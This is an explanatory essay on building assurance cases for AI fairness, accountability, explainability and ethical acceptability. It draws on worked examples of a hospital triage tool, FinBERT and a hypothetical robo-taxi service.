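The first claims in the argument are that a suitably diverse group helped plan the project and define the problem before anyone collected data. Meeting minutes and records can serve as evidence. Kaas and colleagues expect such a group to notice problems that developers may miss, such as clinicians losing their own diagnostic skills or the tool relying too much on body mass index. The next claims are about the data. The developers narrowed 476,000 patient records to 42,000, and the case has to show that they checked for missing or over-represented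 groups.

During development, a clinician checked that the tool's inputs matched what clinicians consider. The developers used the 20 most frequently recorded variables and replaced missing values with the average from other patients. Kaas and colleagues want the case to justify using averages, because different ways of filling gaps can affect fairness differently. People who seldom see a doctor are likely to have more gaps in their records, so averaging could make them look healthier than they are.

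The developers also chose common types of model and kept their software's default performance measures, which were overall accuracy and Cohen's kappa (accuracy adjusted for chance). Kaas and colleagues say that such choices need justification. Neither measure compares groups of patients, so neither can support a claim of fairness between those groups.

The claims about deployment cover fairness to clinicians as well as patients. Clinicians should know whether to treat a prediction like advice from a junior or a senior colleague, and what will happen if they reject it and turn out to be wrong. Otherwise they may take the blame for the tool's failures. If the hospital also expects them to monitor the tool, it has to show why that is fair, perhaps because it pays them for the work or relieves them of other duties.

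*Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Hauer, Adler and Zweig, 2021) starts from tests instead. It combines the assurance case with acceptance test-driven development. In this software method, stakeholders agree on examples of how a system should behave, and developers turn these into tests. The paper's example is a system that helps a company screen job applicants.

The company first brings together its own representatives, developers, testers, lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of the groups that might face discrimination. They describe situations that someone could consider unfair, choose measures that would detect those situations, and record any situation that no measure can detect. They set a threshold for each measure, and developers automate the tests where possible. One test might change the gender on real applications and check whether the decisions change.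 Another might use equal numbers from each group, because in a sample with realistic proportions, errors about a small minority barely affect the average.

The top claim of the resulting case is that the system is "fair enough" for its use. Some claims below it report the test results, and others justify the group's choice of measures. The case also includes claims that the original conditions still hold, for example that nobody has since published a new fairness measure that the group should consider. That would be hard to guarantee, so it would be more realistic to claim that a yearly review is scheduled.

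| | Kaas and colleagues | Hauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Records of decisions, participation, training and monitoring, together with test results | Test results that meet agreed thresholds, and records of how the group chose them |
| Who chooses the measure | The project team, with patients and clinicians involved | A mixed group of experts, stakeholders and members of affected groups |
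| Main strength | It covers unfairness at every stage, including unfairness to staff | Anyone can see whether the system passed, and developers can repeat the tests after every change |
| Main weakness | Claims such as "appropriately diverse" have no clear test | It can overlook unfairness that no measure detects |

Another weakness of the hiring example is the company's goal, which is a system fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. Rejected applicants who never learn how the system ranked them are unlikely to sue, so a system could meet this goal and still be unfair. The method doesn't depend on that goal, and the group could instead set thresholds that rejected applicants would find reasonable. Neither paper reports that its approach made a system fairer. Hauer and colleagues say that industrial trials are needed to show whether their approach is suitable for ethical testing, and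 Kaas and colleagues describe their map of claims as a proof of concept.

A triage team could use the stages from *Fair by design* to find the claims it needs, then use the hiring method to set thresholds for those it can measure.

### Unfairness that the measures miss

All four measures use only the tool's outputs, the outcomes and the patients' groups. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that they can't distinguish some situations that people would judge differently. For example, one hospital's tool might rely on breathing rate and another's on postcode, yet both could produce exactly the figures in the triage example. Critics object that a system can pass every statistical test and still be unfair in the problem it was built to solve, who has access to it and how people use it.

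The triage tool ranks people who have already reached the hospital. If patients in group B arrive in a worse state because they can't get appointments with a family doctor, an evening clinic might help them more than any improvement in the tool. Comparing detection rates would not reveal this. The hospital could provide better evidence by keeping a dated record of the alternatives it considered, why it rejected them, and what patients from group B thought. If it signed the contract for the tool before asking those patients, a reviewer could tell from the dates that their views could not have affected the choice.

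People who never reach the emergency department are missing from the figures. Some may stay away because they speak little English or fear a bill. The hospital could interview them with the help of local community workers, and ask someone who needs an interpreter to go through the process from the entrance to the triage desk. If the interviews suggest that many people stay away, ambulance and death records might help show how many.

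Nurses can also use the tool unfairly without changing its results. They may override its flags more often for patients who are drunk or rude, or trust it too much when the department is busy. Observation on different shifts, interviews with staff, training records and a written rule for when nurses disagree with the tool would help show whether this is happening. Interviews alone would be weaker evidence, since few people readily admit to treating some patients worse.

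This evidence can reveal a cause of unfairness, but it rarely shows how many people are affected. It is also easy to produce weak evidence of this kind, such as minutes that record that a diverse group met but not what it changed. The hospital therefore needs both kinds of evidence. If observers see nurses ignoring flags for some patients, the team should count how often that happens in each patient group.

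### Language models

Language models make fairness evidence harder to collect because the same model can serve many purposes. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) applies the assurance approach to FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. FinBERT labels news as positive, negative or neutral, and investors can use these labels in their decisions. The fairness concern was that the model might misread news from the Global South and so contribute to a lack of investment there.

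They divided the claims into those about the data, the model and its interaction with users. Much of the evidence came from documents that developers often produce anyway, such as model cards, which describe a model's intended use, performance and limits. Their software logs new test results and can copy them into these documents to keep the evidence for the case up to date.

The model's reported accuracy was 0.88 on its original data but 0.57 on Indian financial news. Tests of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds showed no significant differences between groups. In another test, the model classified a report about collapsing car sales in Europe as positive with complete confidence, although the correct label was negative. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the classification, which Sabuncuoglu and colleagues took as a sign of unreliability rather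 than unfairness.

That is a reasonable reading of one sentence, but the drop in accuracy may itself be a fairness problem. If the model interprets Indian news less accurately than European news, its errors affect Indian companies more. Comparisons between groups within the Indian data could miss this. The drop doesn't prove unfairness, because the two datasets may also differ in difficulty or in how people labelled them. A better test would use news from both regions, labelled by the same people under the same rules.

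FinBERT is still an easy case because it gives one of three answers, which a team can count. Suppose the hospital used a general-purpose model to read nurses' notes and recommend a queue. The team could count its recommendations as before, and change only the patient's group in several hundred notes to see whether the recommendations changed. But if the model wrote a summary for the doctor, the team would have no recommendations to count. Clinicians would first have to agree on what makes a summary worse, such as leaving out a dangerous symptom, and then look for those faults without knowing which group each patient belonged to.

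The supplier's fairness tests could not replace this work. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues warn of the "portability trap", moving a system to a new setting where its original assumptions may not hold. A model that treats job applicants equally may still write poorer summaries for patients who describe their pain in unfamiliar words. The hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

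## Showing who is accountable and what can be explained

Fairness tests can show how often the triage tool misses patients, but the family of a missed patient will also want to know who has to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it has done, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

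This definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. Publishing a model's test results isn't enough, because no particular body has to examine them, and neither is consulting patients before launch, because an actor gives an account after it has acted. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure.

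*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) applies these roles to AI. The actors include a system's developers and users, and the forums include courts, supervisors and auditors. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party. This matters in a hospital, where a regulator might be satisfied with answers that the patient never hears.

Each part of the relationship can become a property claim. The claims below are illustrative.

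| Part of the relationship | Property claim for the triage tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named party | One senior doctor answers for the hospital's use of the tool, and one manager at the supplier answers for the model | Dated appointments, and records of what each has approved, changed or stopped |
| A duty to explain | The hospital can reconstruct any triage decision from the past three years | Decision logs, and tests in which an outsider reconstructs past decisions |
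| A forum that can question and judge | Any patient can ask for a review by a panel that had no part in approving the tool | The panel's membership, its questions, the replies and its rulings |
| Consequences | When the panel upholds a challenge, the patient receives the remedy within 30 days and the hospital corrects the cause | Confirmation from patients, and records of the correction |

A name on a form is only weak evidence of who is accountable. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, distinguish whether an organisation has identified accountable people from whether others believe that these are the right people and can bear their share of responsibility. A hospital that named a junior data analyst would have identified someone, but few patients would accept the choice.

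In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models and found that organisations routinely use these models without a named accountable party, a traceable record of how the model produced an output, or a defined route to correction and redress. They also found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, what evidence the reviewers use and what authority they have to overrule it.

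### Tracing one contested decision

Suppose a man of 58 arrives at the emergency department at 2.40 one morning, short of breath. (The case is invented.) The tool gives him a low-risk score, the nurse sends him to the ordinary queue, and four hours later he needs intensive care. His daughter asks why he had to wait. With complete records, investigators can work backwards:

1. They start with the decision log, which holds the time, the inputs, the score, the reasons on the nurse's screen and her choice of queue. The tool received a breathing rate of 16, although the ambulance crew had written down 26.
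2. The log also gives the model version. The investigators take a stored copy of that version, enter 26 and see whether the tool would have flagged the man.
3. From the training data record for that version, they learn which hospitals and years the data came from, and whether the data included many people with the man's lung disease.
4. The approval record shows who accepted this version, which test results they saw and what conditions they set.
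5. The list of appointments in force that night identifies the person who has to answer for the tool, in this case the head of emergency medicine.

Suppose the log has no field for the model version, and the supplier replaced version 4.1 with version 4.2 at some point that night. The investigators test both versions with the correct breathing rate, and only version 4.1 flags the man. If version 4.1 was running, the typing error explains the low score, and the hospital should change how staff enter readings. If version 4.2 was running, the correct rate would have made no difference, and the problem would lie in the new model, which nobody at the hospital had approved.

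Because one field is missing, the investigators can't tell which is true, even though every other document is in order. The head of emergency medicine can point out that she approved only version 4.1, and the supplier can reply that version 4.1 may still have been running. The records clearly connect only the nurse to the decision, so she may be blamed for a failure that wasn't hers.

A language model would need a more detailed version record. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, suppliers change a model's weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, and the organisations using it change the documents it retrieves information from. The hospital would have to log all these changes to know what was running on a given night.

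The daughter could not have found the typing error herself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that people often cannot see errors made in entering, transferring or collecting their data, and recommends telling them which information about them went into a decision. It also proves that, if the decision model is otherwise correct, a person has grounds to contest a decision when correcting a wrong input would reverse it. The hospital can test this by running the model again with a breathing rate of 26, but only if it has kept the model that made the decision.

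### What each document contributes

A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, from whom and for what purpose. In the man's case, it could reveal that the training data included few people with his disease. The model card for version 4.2 would show whether the supplier had tested that version on breathless patients and which uses it advised against. Only the decision log records anything about this patient, but it can't show whether the model was suitable for him, so investigators need all three, linked by a version number.

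Burr and Leslie argue that datasheets and model cards can't replace changes in an organisation's culture and people's attitudes. The documents are also limited as evidence of accountability, because they can help a review panel ask better questions but don't give the daughter a panel or oblige anyone to answer its questions.

### How much of the model people need to understand

The nurse and the investigators need different explanations. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, explain what a team must do to support the claim that a system is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". The team first asks why the project needs interpretability. It must then show that its interpretability method provides the relevant kind of information and is faithful to the model. It must also show that explanations are given at the right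 time, in the right setting and to the right audience, in a format that suits that audience.

The nurse might need to see two or three reasons next to the score within seconds. The investigators need the full inputs and a working copy of the model, possibly months later. The triage case should therefore contain one interpretability claim for the nurse and another for the investigators.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Neither network is interpretable by itself, but clinicians can inspect the map and normally work in a similar order, so Ward and Habli argue that the system's logic is transparent to clinicians. They add that this account of the logic is faithful by definition.

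It accurately reflects the order of the steps, but a clinician can check the map against the scan and still not know why the second network reached that diagnosis from that map. The example supports only the narrow claim of transparent system logic. A hospital that shortened this to "the system is transparent" would be claiming much more than the evidence shows.

Many systems have no such intermediate step, and their developers rely on software that explains an output afterwards. Ward and Habli warn that these explanations can mislead even when they match the model closely. They may not capture causes, several very different ones may fit equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a different explanation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety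 by themselves.

Burr and Leslie object that Ward and Habli's pattern ties interpretability to safety and so separates it from goals such as informed consent, though they accept that a team could include such goals at the pattern's first step. In triage, the objection matters mostly for patients, because a nurse may have all the explanation she needs to work safely while a patient doesn't know that software helped decide his place in the queue.

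### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established measures of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures suit explanations that pick out a few important inputs. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when the model receives only those inputs, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those inputs are removed, so higher is better.

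Suppose a simplified triage tool uses a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level and age to estimate a 0.90 probability that the patient will deteriorate. Breathing rate and oxygen level carry the same information, so either one alone, or both together, would produce a probability of 0.70. Age alone would produce 0.30, and age with either of the other readings would produce 0.90.

| Explanation | Score with only these inputs | Sufficiency | Score without them | Comprehensiveness |
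|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate and age | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Breathing rate and oxygen level | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The first explanation is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. A doctor who wants to know whether the score has an adequate basis could prefer the first, because it is enough to reproduce the score. Someone looking for faulty readings would learn more from the second, because the score depends most heavily on that pair of readings.

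Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by the purpose and setting of the explanation. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the "principal reasons". They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. An assurance case that cites a faithfulness score therefore needs a warrant for the measure, just as one that cites a fairness result does.

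Language models can explain their own answers, but these explanations may be convincing without being faithful. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and cite the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a concept changed the answer in only 23.3% of cases (21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong).

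These figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. In the three-input example, removing the breathing rate alone would leave the score at 0.90, although the tool does use it. A language model may likewise rely on a symptom and still reach the same answer from the others when that symptom is removed. Chance could also inflate the figures, because the models sometimes changed their answers when Bolla and colleagues repeated a question. When a model's answer is uncertain, almost any edit is likely to change it, which might partly explain the higher figure for wrong answers. Most of the models were also small or dated.

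In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. So when a second model confirms a diagnosis, a hospital learns little about whether the first model's stated reasons are right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other AI models then predicted how the first would judge a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two characteristics. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, and the measure was:

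gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them.

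This is good evidence that explanations contain information about how models decide. The predictors were AI models, though, so it is unknown whether nurses would benefit as much. The results are also of limited help with a single contested decision, because the daughter can't tell whether her father's explanation is one of the misleading ones. To check it, the hospital would still have to change the inputs and run the model again.

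### Testing whether the recipient can act on it

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She knows the reasons but may have no way to challenge the correctness of the decision.

What a loan applicant needs depends on what she wants to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. The applicant might use advice on reducing her debts to get a loan next year. Recourse hardly exists in triage, because a patient can't change his symptoms. He needs a quick way to ask for a second assessment while he is still waiting, and his family may later need evidence for a complaint.

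Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether they can use it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age to claim a US state pension in hypothetical cases. During practice, a third received explanations with new information about how the best age depends on the case, another third received explanations that added nothing, and the rest received no explanation. All then took a test without help.

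People given the informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given the empty ones (p = 0.0025). Compared with people given no explanation, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036), but the difference in errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Yet participants rated the informative and empty explanations as equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar result with chess puzzles, where informative explanations raised scores but not satisfaction.

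Both experiments were about learning a task, which is different from challenging a hospital. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of 14 people in medicine and education, suggests that developers should write down what they expect users to do with an explanation and then check whether they do it. The hospital could give volunteers a sample triage record with one wrong reading, along with an explanation, and count how many find the error and ask for a correction. Giving a second group the same record without the explanation would show whether the explanation helped.

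### Claims that people can check

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), extracts from her Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and check it. Publishing more doesn't necessarily help them, because "a flood of uncheckable information" gives them no basis for trust. One page with the breathing rate of 16 and the name of someone who must reply to her would help the daughter more than 300 pages of test reports.

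O'Neill also criticises the accountability systems then in use for taking up professionals' time and judging them by whatever was easy to measure. She wanted professionals to answer instead to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. Her argument that the existing systems had failed is weaker. She points out that reports of mistrust grew as controls and disclosure increased, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. She herself doubts elsewhere in the lectures that opinion polls show whom people really trust.

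One objection is that few patients could check a claim about error rates, however well the hospital presented it. O'Neill accepts that people often have to rely on someone else's expertise, and Zhu and colleagues similarly allow for people trusting a third party to examine the system for them. Patients then need to know who checked the claim and whether that person is independent of the hospital and the supplier.

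In *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, proposes using assurance cases to organise "process-based explanations". These describe how an organisation designed and managed a system rather than why the system produced one output. The regulator recommends a layered approach in which, as Burr and Leslie also suggest, different readers get different levels of detail, and the person affected receives a summary in plain language. Suppliers can also prepare a case for their customers, who pass the relevant parts on to the people affected. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act and may change.

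This arrangement could prevent the flood O'Neill describes, but a short summary may be just as hard to check as a long report. So that patients don't have to take the hospital's summary on trust, each statement in it should refer to a numbered claim in the full case, and the patient should be able to send someone competent to inspect the evidence for that claim.

### Telling accountability from paperwork

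Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most accountability mechanisms for language models are supported by argument rather than measurement. A hospital can measure how well its own mechanisms work, most directly by choosing past triage decisions at random and asking someone outside the project to reconstruct each one, from the patient's readings to the person who approved the model. If 20 out of 20 attempts succeed, up to about one in seven decisions could still have incomplete records, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 60 out of 60 succeed, the figure falls to about one in 20. The sample should include extra decisions from nights and from the days after a software update, when records are most likely to be missing.

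The number of complaints is harder to interpret. A year without any may mean that the tool works well, or that patients don't know it exists. The hospital can compare complaints with errors it finds by other means. If a review of medical records identifies 50 patients whom the tool wrongly scored as low risk, and only one family has complained, patients and families probably don't know about their right to challenge a score or can't easily use it. When the panel upholds complaints, the hospital should count the remedies patients receive, since a ruling alone doesn't help them.

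The hospital should also test whether the responsible doctor can block an update. A record with no rejected updates doesn't show whether the doctor can, because all the updates may have been good. The hospital could submit a deliberately faulty update to a copy of the system that isn't used for patient care, and see whether the approval process catches it.

If nurses spend one extra minute on the log for each of 200 patients, the department loses more than three hours of nursing time a day. The hospital should therefore collect times, inputs and version numbers automatically, and ask nurses only for what software can't record, such as why they overrode a score. It can drop a field once outsiders have shown that they can reconstruct decisions without it.

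## Weighing benefits, harms and autonomy together

The triage log shows how accountability and safety can compete. An extra minute of record-keeping for each patient makes the hospital more accountable, but it takes nurses away from the people waiting. The hospital could write a sound case for each aim without settling whether the records are worth the lost nursing time, or whether it should use the tool at all. For Zhou and Chen, for example, the claim of an ethics assurance case is that a model meets its defined ethical requirements, but a system can meet all of its requirements even if they leave out the people who lose most from it.

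In *Ethics in conversation* (2023), Kaas, Porter and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that is perfectly effective, good value, explainable and unbiased. They argue that these findings together still don't justify using it, because a system that makes or influences clinical decisions changes how care works. For instance, it might leave junior doctors with too little practice at diagnosis.

Porter and colleagues designed their PRAISE pattern to support one overall claim, that using a particular system for its intended purpose in its intended context is ethically acceptable. They made the claim about use because use covers both design and operation. Using an unethically built system is unacceptable even with good intentions, and a well-built system can still be misused.

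### How PRAISE fits together

PRAISE uses the four classic principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (bringing benefit), non-maleficence (causing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. The team works through the first three separately, producing a table, called a matrix, for each. It then uses these matrices in the justice argument.

For beneficence, the team lists the groups that stand to benefit and records what kind of benefit each can expect, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and how the team will monitor it. The likelihoods need evidence because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson puts it, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". This step goes further than new AI regulations, which, Kaas and colleagues note, do not generally require anyone to show that a system will bring benefit.

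For non-maleficence, the team records the kind, likelihood and severity of each risk, and how it will control the risk for as long as the system is in use. The risks include physical injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination, unemployment and environmental damage. The matrix shows the risk that remains after the safeguards. This remaining risk is acceptable if it is small, if the people who bear it also benefit, or if the benefits are overriding.

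The autonomy argument covers only people close to the system. The team has to show that the system doesn't unduly nudge or deceive them, that it responds to what they would consider important, that they can consent or opt out, and that they can intervene if it goes wrong. Where individual consent isn't feasible, Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent on their behalf.

The three matrices are interdependent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that human oversight is a weaker safeguard when people lack autonomy. If the hospital stopped nurses from overriding triage scores, the team would have to revise the risk matrix as well as the autonomy matrix.

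Transparency has a supporting role. People need enough information to judge each claim, and that information has to be true, relevant and clear. Porter and colleagues take these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Because transparency can also do harm, they don't count it as a core principle. For example, a developer can hide bad intentions behind too much information, or use information about people against them.

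In the justice argument, the team asks whether benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are equitably distributed. An equitable distribution takes account of existing injustices and differences between groups and treats people fairly in light of them, so it need not be equal. The team first removes unacceptable combinations of benefit and risk, then checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities, and finally seeks agreement on the remaining trade-offs.

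### The robo-taxi service

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table lists their examples for each group.

| Affected party | Possible benefits | Possible remaining risks | Possible limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night may have to share with a drunken group |
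| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the taxis' cameras, worse detection of groups missing from the training data | They may change their daily habits because of the taxis, or be unable to stop a faulty one |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | As for other road users |
| Workers who build and run the service | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | Possible, but without an example |
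| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not assessed |
| City council | Greater efficiency, lower costs | Possible, but without an example | Not assessed |

The row for taxi drivers is enough to defeat the case. Under PRAISE, no group may bear only risk, any group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. If the team can't remove such a problem by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

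In an invented example, passengers make five million trips a year and save £2 on each, or £10 million in total. Meanwhile, 300 taxi drivers lose £15,000 each, or £4.5 million in total. The city gains £5.5 million overall, but the case fails because the drivers lose money and gain nothing. It would fail even if only three drivers lost that much, although their combined loss of £45,000 would be less than 0.5% of the passengers' gain.

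This doesn't necessarily give a small group the power to block a useful service. A levy of 90p a trip would replace the income of all 300 drivers and still leave passengers £1.10 better off. Compensating three drivers would take less than a penny a trip. Porter and colleagues suggest retraining or redeployment, which might suit a 30-year-old driver but be nearly worthless to a 62-year-old, so the team would need evidence that the drivers benefit from what it offers.

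The result also depends on how the team groups people. In their list of people at risk, Porter and colleagues put taxi drivers in the same category as pedestrians and residents. That category as a whole gets cleaner air, so a team that assessed it as one group could conclude that nobody bears risk without benefit. Teams can guard against this by splitting any group whose members could disagree about whether the service is good for them.

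The check for entrenched inequality identifies problems within groups that benefit overall. For example, passengers may benefit on average while those with disabilities can't get into the vehicles. The service may also displace cheaper transport, so that poorer residents have to go further to find an affordable journey.

For the remaining trade-offs, Porter and colleagues use reflective equilibrium, which Burr and Leslie use to interpret principles. Here, affected people and experts from several fields adjust the plan itself until all of them can endorse it. In the example, they might accept the service only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when air quality falls below an agreed level. They might also require privacy guarantees, changes to the streets for vulnerable people, and compensation for the taxi drivers.

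### Could anyone reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues call the use of a system ethically acceptable if no affected party could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from the social contract tradition, particularly Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Whether anyone actually objects doesn't determine whether the use is acceptable, because anyone can object to anything, and people with good reason to object may stay silent. For example, a driver who loses his livelihood so that other people can save £2 has a stronger objection than a taxi company that wants to keep its monopoly, but the driver may not know about the plan.

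The standard can look circular. Porter and colleagues argue that nobody could reasonably object to an equitable distribution, but people may be unable to tell whether a distribution is equitable without asking who could reasonably object to it. A team can avoid this circularity by comparing what each person would lose under each option. A passenger loses 90p of a saving if there is a levy, and a driver loses £15,000 if there isn't. That difference is a reason for the levy, and the team doesn't have to decide first whether either outcome is fair.

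The main alternative is to add up costs and benefits and choose the option with the highest total. In its usual form, cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, while PRAISE requires that the losers actually receive something. However, adding up has the advantages of giving weight to small benefits for large numbers of people and showing what is lost when a system is refused.

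Suppose that human-driven taxis kill 20 people a year in some country, two of them cyclists, and that robo-taxis would kill ten, four of them cyclists. Switching to robo-taxis would halve total deaths but double the number of cyclists killed. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that distributing risk fairly should count alongside reducing total injuries and deaths. On that view, cyclists would have a serious complaint about the switch.

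The strength of the cyclists' objection depends on the alternatives. If the taxis could protect cyclists by slowing down near cycle lanes, the cyclists could reasonably reject the faster version, because the change would delay passengers by only a few minutes. If no such change would work, passengers and pedestrians have an even stronger objection to keeping human drivers, because 12 more of them would die each year. PRAISE includes a test for the decision to deploy but no matching test for the decision not to. A team should apply the standard to both decisions, and to other options such as more buses.

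Another approach is to set fixed limits that no benefit can outweigh, like UNESCO's rule against social scoring. Robohub's *ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, a summary of a European report, combines limits with total benefit by recommending that safety improvements distribute risk fairly and respect basic rights. Fixed limits protect people when compensation is the wrong remedy. For example, cheaper fares wouldn't make it acceptable for the robo-taxis' cameras to enable constant surveillance of residents. But a limit has to be narrow, because a rule against any added risk of death would prohibit ordinary taxis too.

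PRAISE lies between the two approaches. Its barred combinations work like fixed limits, but compensation can remove some of them, and large benefits can justify some risk. It would be reasonable to first rule out options that violate basic rights, then those with distributions that someone could reasonably reject, and to use total benefit only to choose among the remaining options.

### Vague thresholds, unequal power and absent people

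PRAISE depends on words such as "tolerable", "undue" and "unjustified" but sets no thresholds for them. Munn criticises AI ethics principles as meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that they explain their contested terms, provide a place to argue about trade-offs and leave room for detailed work on matters such as data quality. They also expect regulation to make ethical concerns harder to ignore. They intend the pattern to support human judgement rather than replace it with a calculation.

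This answers the charge that the principles are empty, but two teams could still reach opposite conclusions from the same matrices. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical limitation is the lack of defined measurements, including for psychological harm and limits on autonomy, and suggest recording the uncertainty in the matrices. Safety engineers face a milder version of this problem when they reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, because they can partly rely on industry norms to decide what that means. Burr and Leslie are unsure whether that approach would transfer to ethical assurance.

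Even good measurements might not be comparable. Kaas and colleagues point out that no common scale exists for weighing a patient's physical health against a clinician's professional competence, let alone against a loss of autonomy. A team can still make some decisions without one. It can choose a version of a service that is better for every group than the alternative, and in the levy example it only has to judge that £15,000 matters more to a driver than 90p does to a passenger.

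Unequal bargaining power is harder to deal with. Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues think it more practical to hold participants to a shared aim of finding an outcome they could justify to everyone. They want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on that aim. They warn that the process could otherwise serve the dominant interests.

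These safeguards may not be enough. Agreement requires that nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise, and a company can find almost any cost unpalatable. It can also take its taxis to another city, while a driver with rent to pay may accept a poor offer. A reviewer should therefore examine the terms of the agreement as well as the signatures. The drivers should also have a say in appointing the ethicist, because both the operator and the council, which expects to save money, have an interest in the result.

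Some affected people can't take part, such as young children, workers at the far end of a supply chain or people not yet born. Porter and colleagues would let trusted representatives speak for them. But they leave open how far up the supply chain and into the future a team should look, and warn that a narrow scope can become "a form of wilful myopia". Representation works best for groups that can choose and dismiss their representative, as taxi drivers can through a union. The people who label images for the taxis' training data may have no such organisation. If the team has no evidence about them, it should say so in the top claim and call the service acceptable only for the groups it examined.

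### Arranging two goals in one case

Burr and Leslie's four ways of arranging fairness and explainability show why the layout of a case matters when goals conflict. Suppose the triage team must choose between a simple model, whose reasons nurses can easily check, and a complex model, whose explanations are unreliable. Detection rates for two groups of patients differ by five percentage points with the simple model and by one point with the complex model. The table applies each arrangement to this example.

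| Arrangement | Model it tends to favour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability supports fairness | The complex one, if its explanations are good enough for fairness | Patients' own interest in understanding a decision may drop out |
| Fairness supports explainability | The simple one, if its explanations serve both groups | The gap in detection may count for little |
| Equal goals with some shared claims | Neither, until the team resolves the conflict | The layout provides no way to resolve it |
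| Two separate cases | Either, depending on which case someone reads | The team may use a different model to support each case |

Burr and Leslie don't recommend one arrangement for every project, because the right relation between the goals depends on context. Putting one goal under the other makes sense when it is only a means to the other, such as when explanations matter only for finding biased scores. If each goal matters for its own sake, ranking them equally is more honest because it keeps the conflict visible. Writing a separate case for each goal is the riskiest choice, and a team that does so should at least state that both cases describe the same version of the system.

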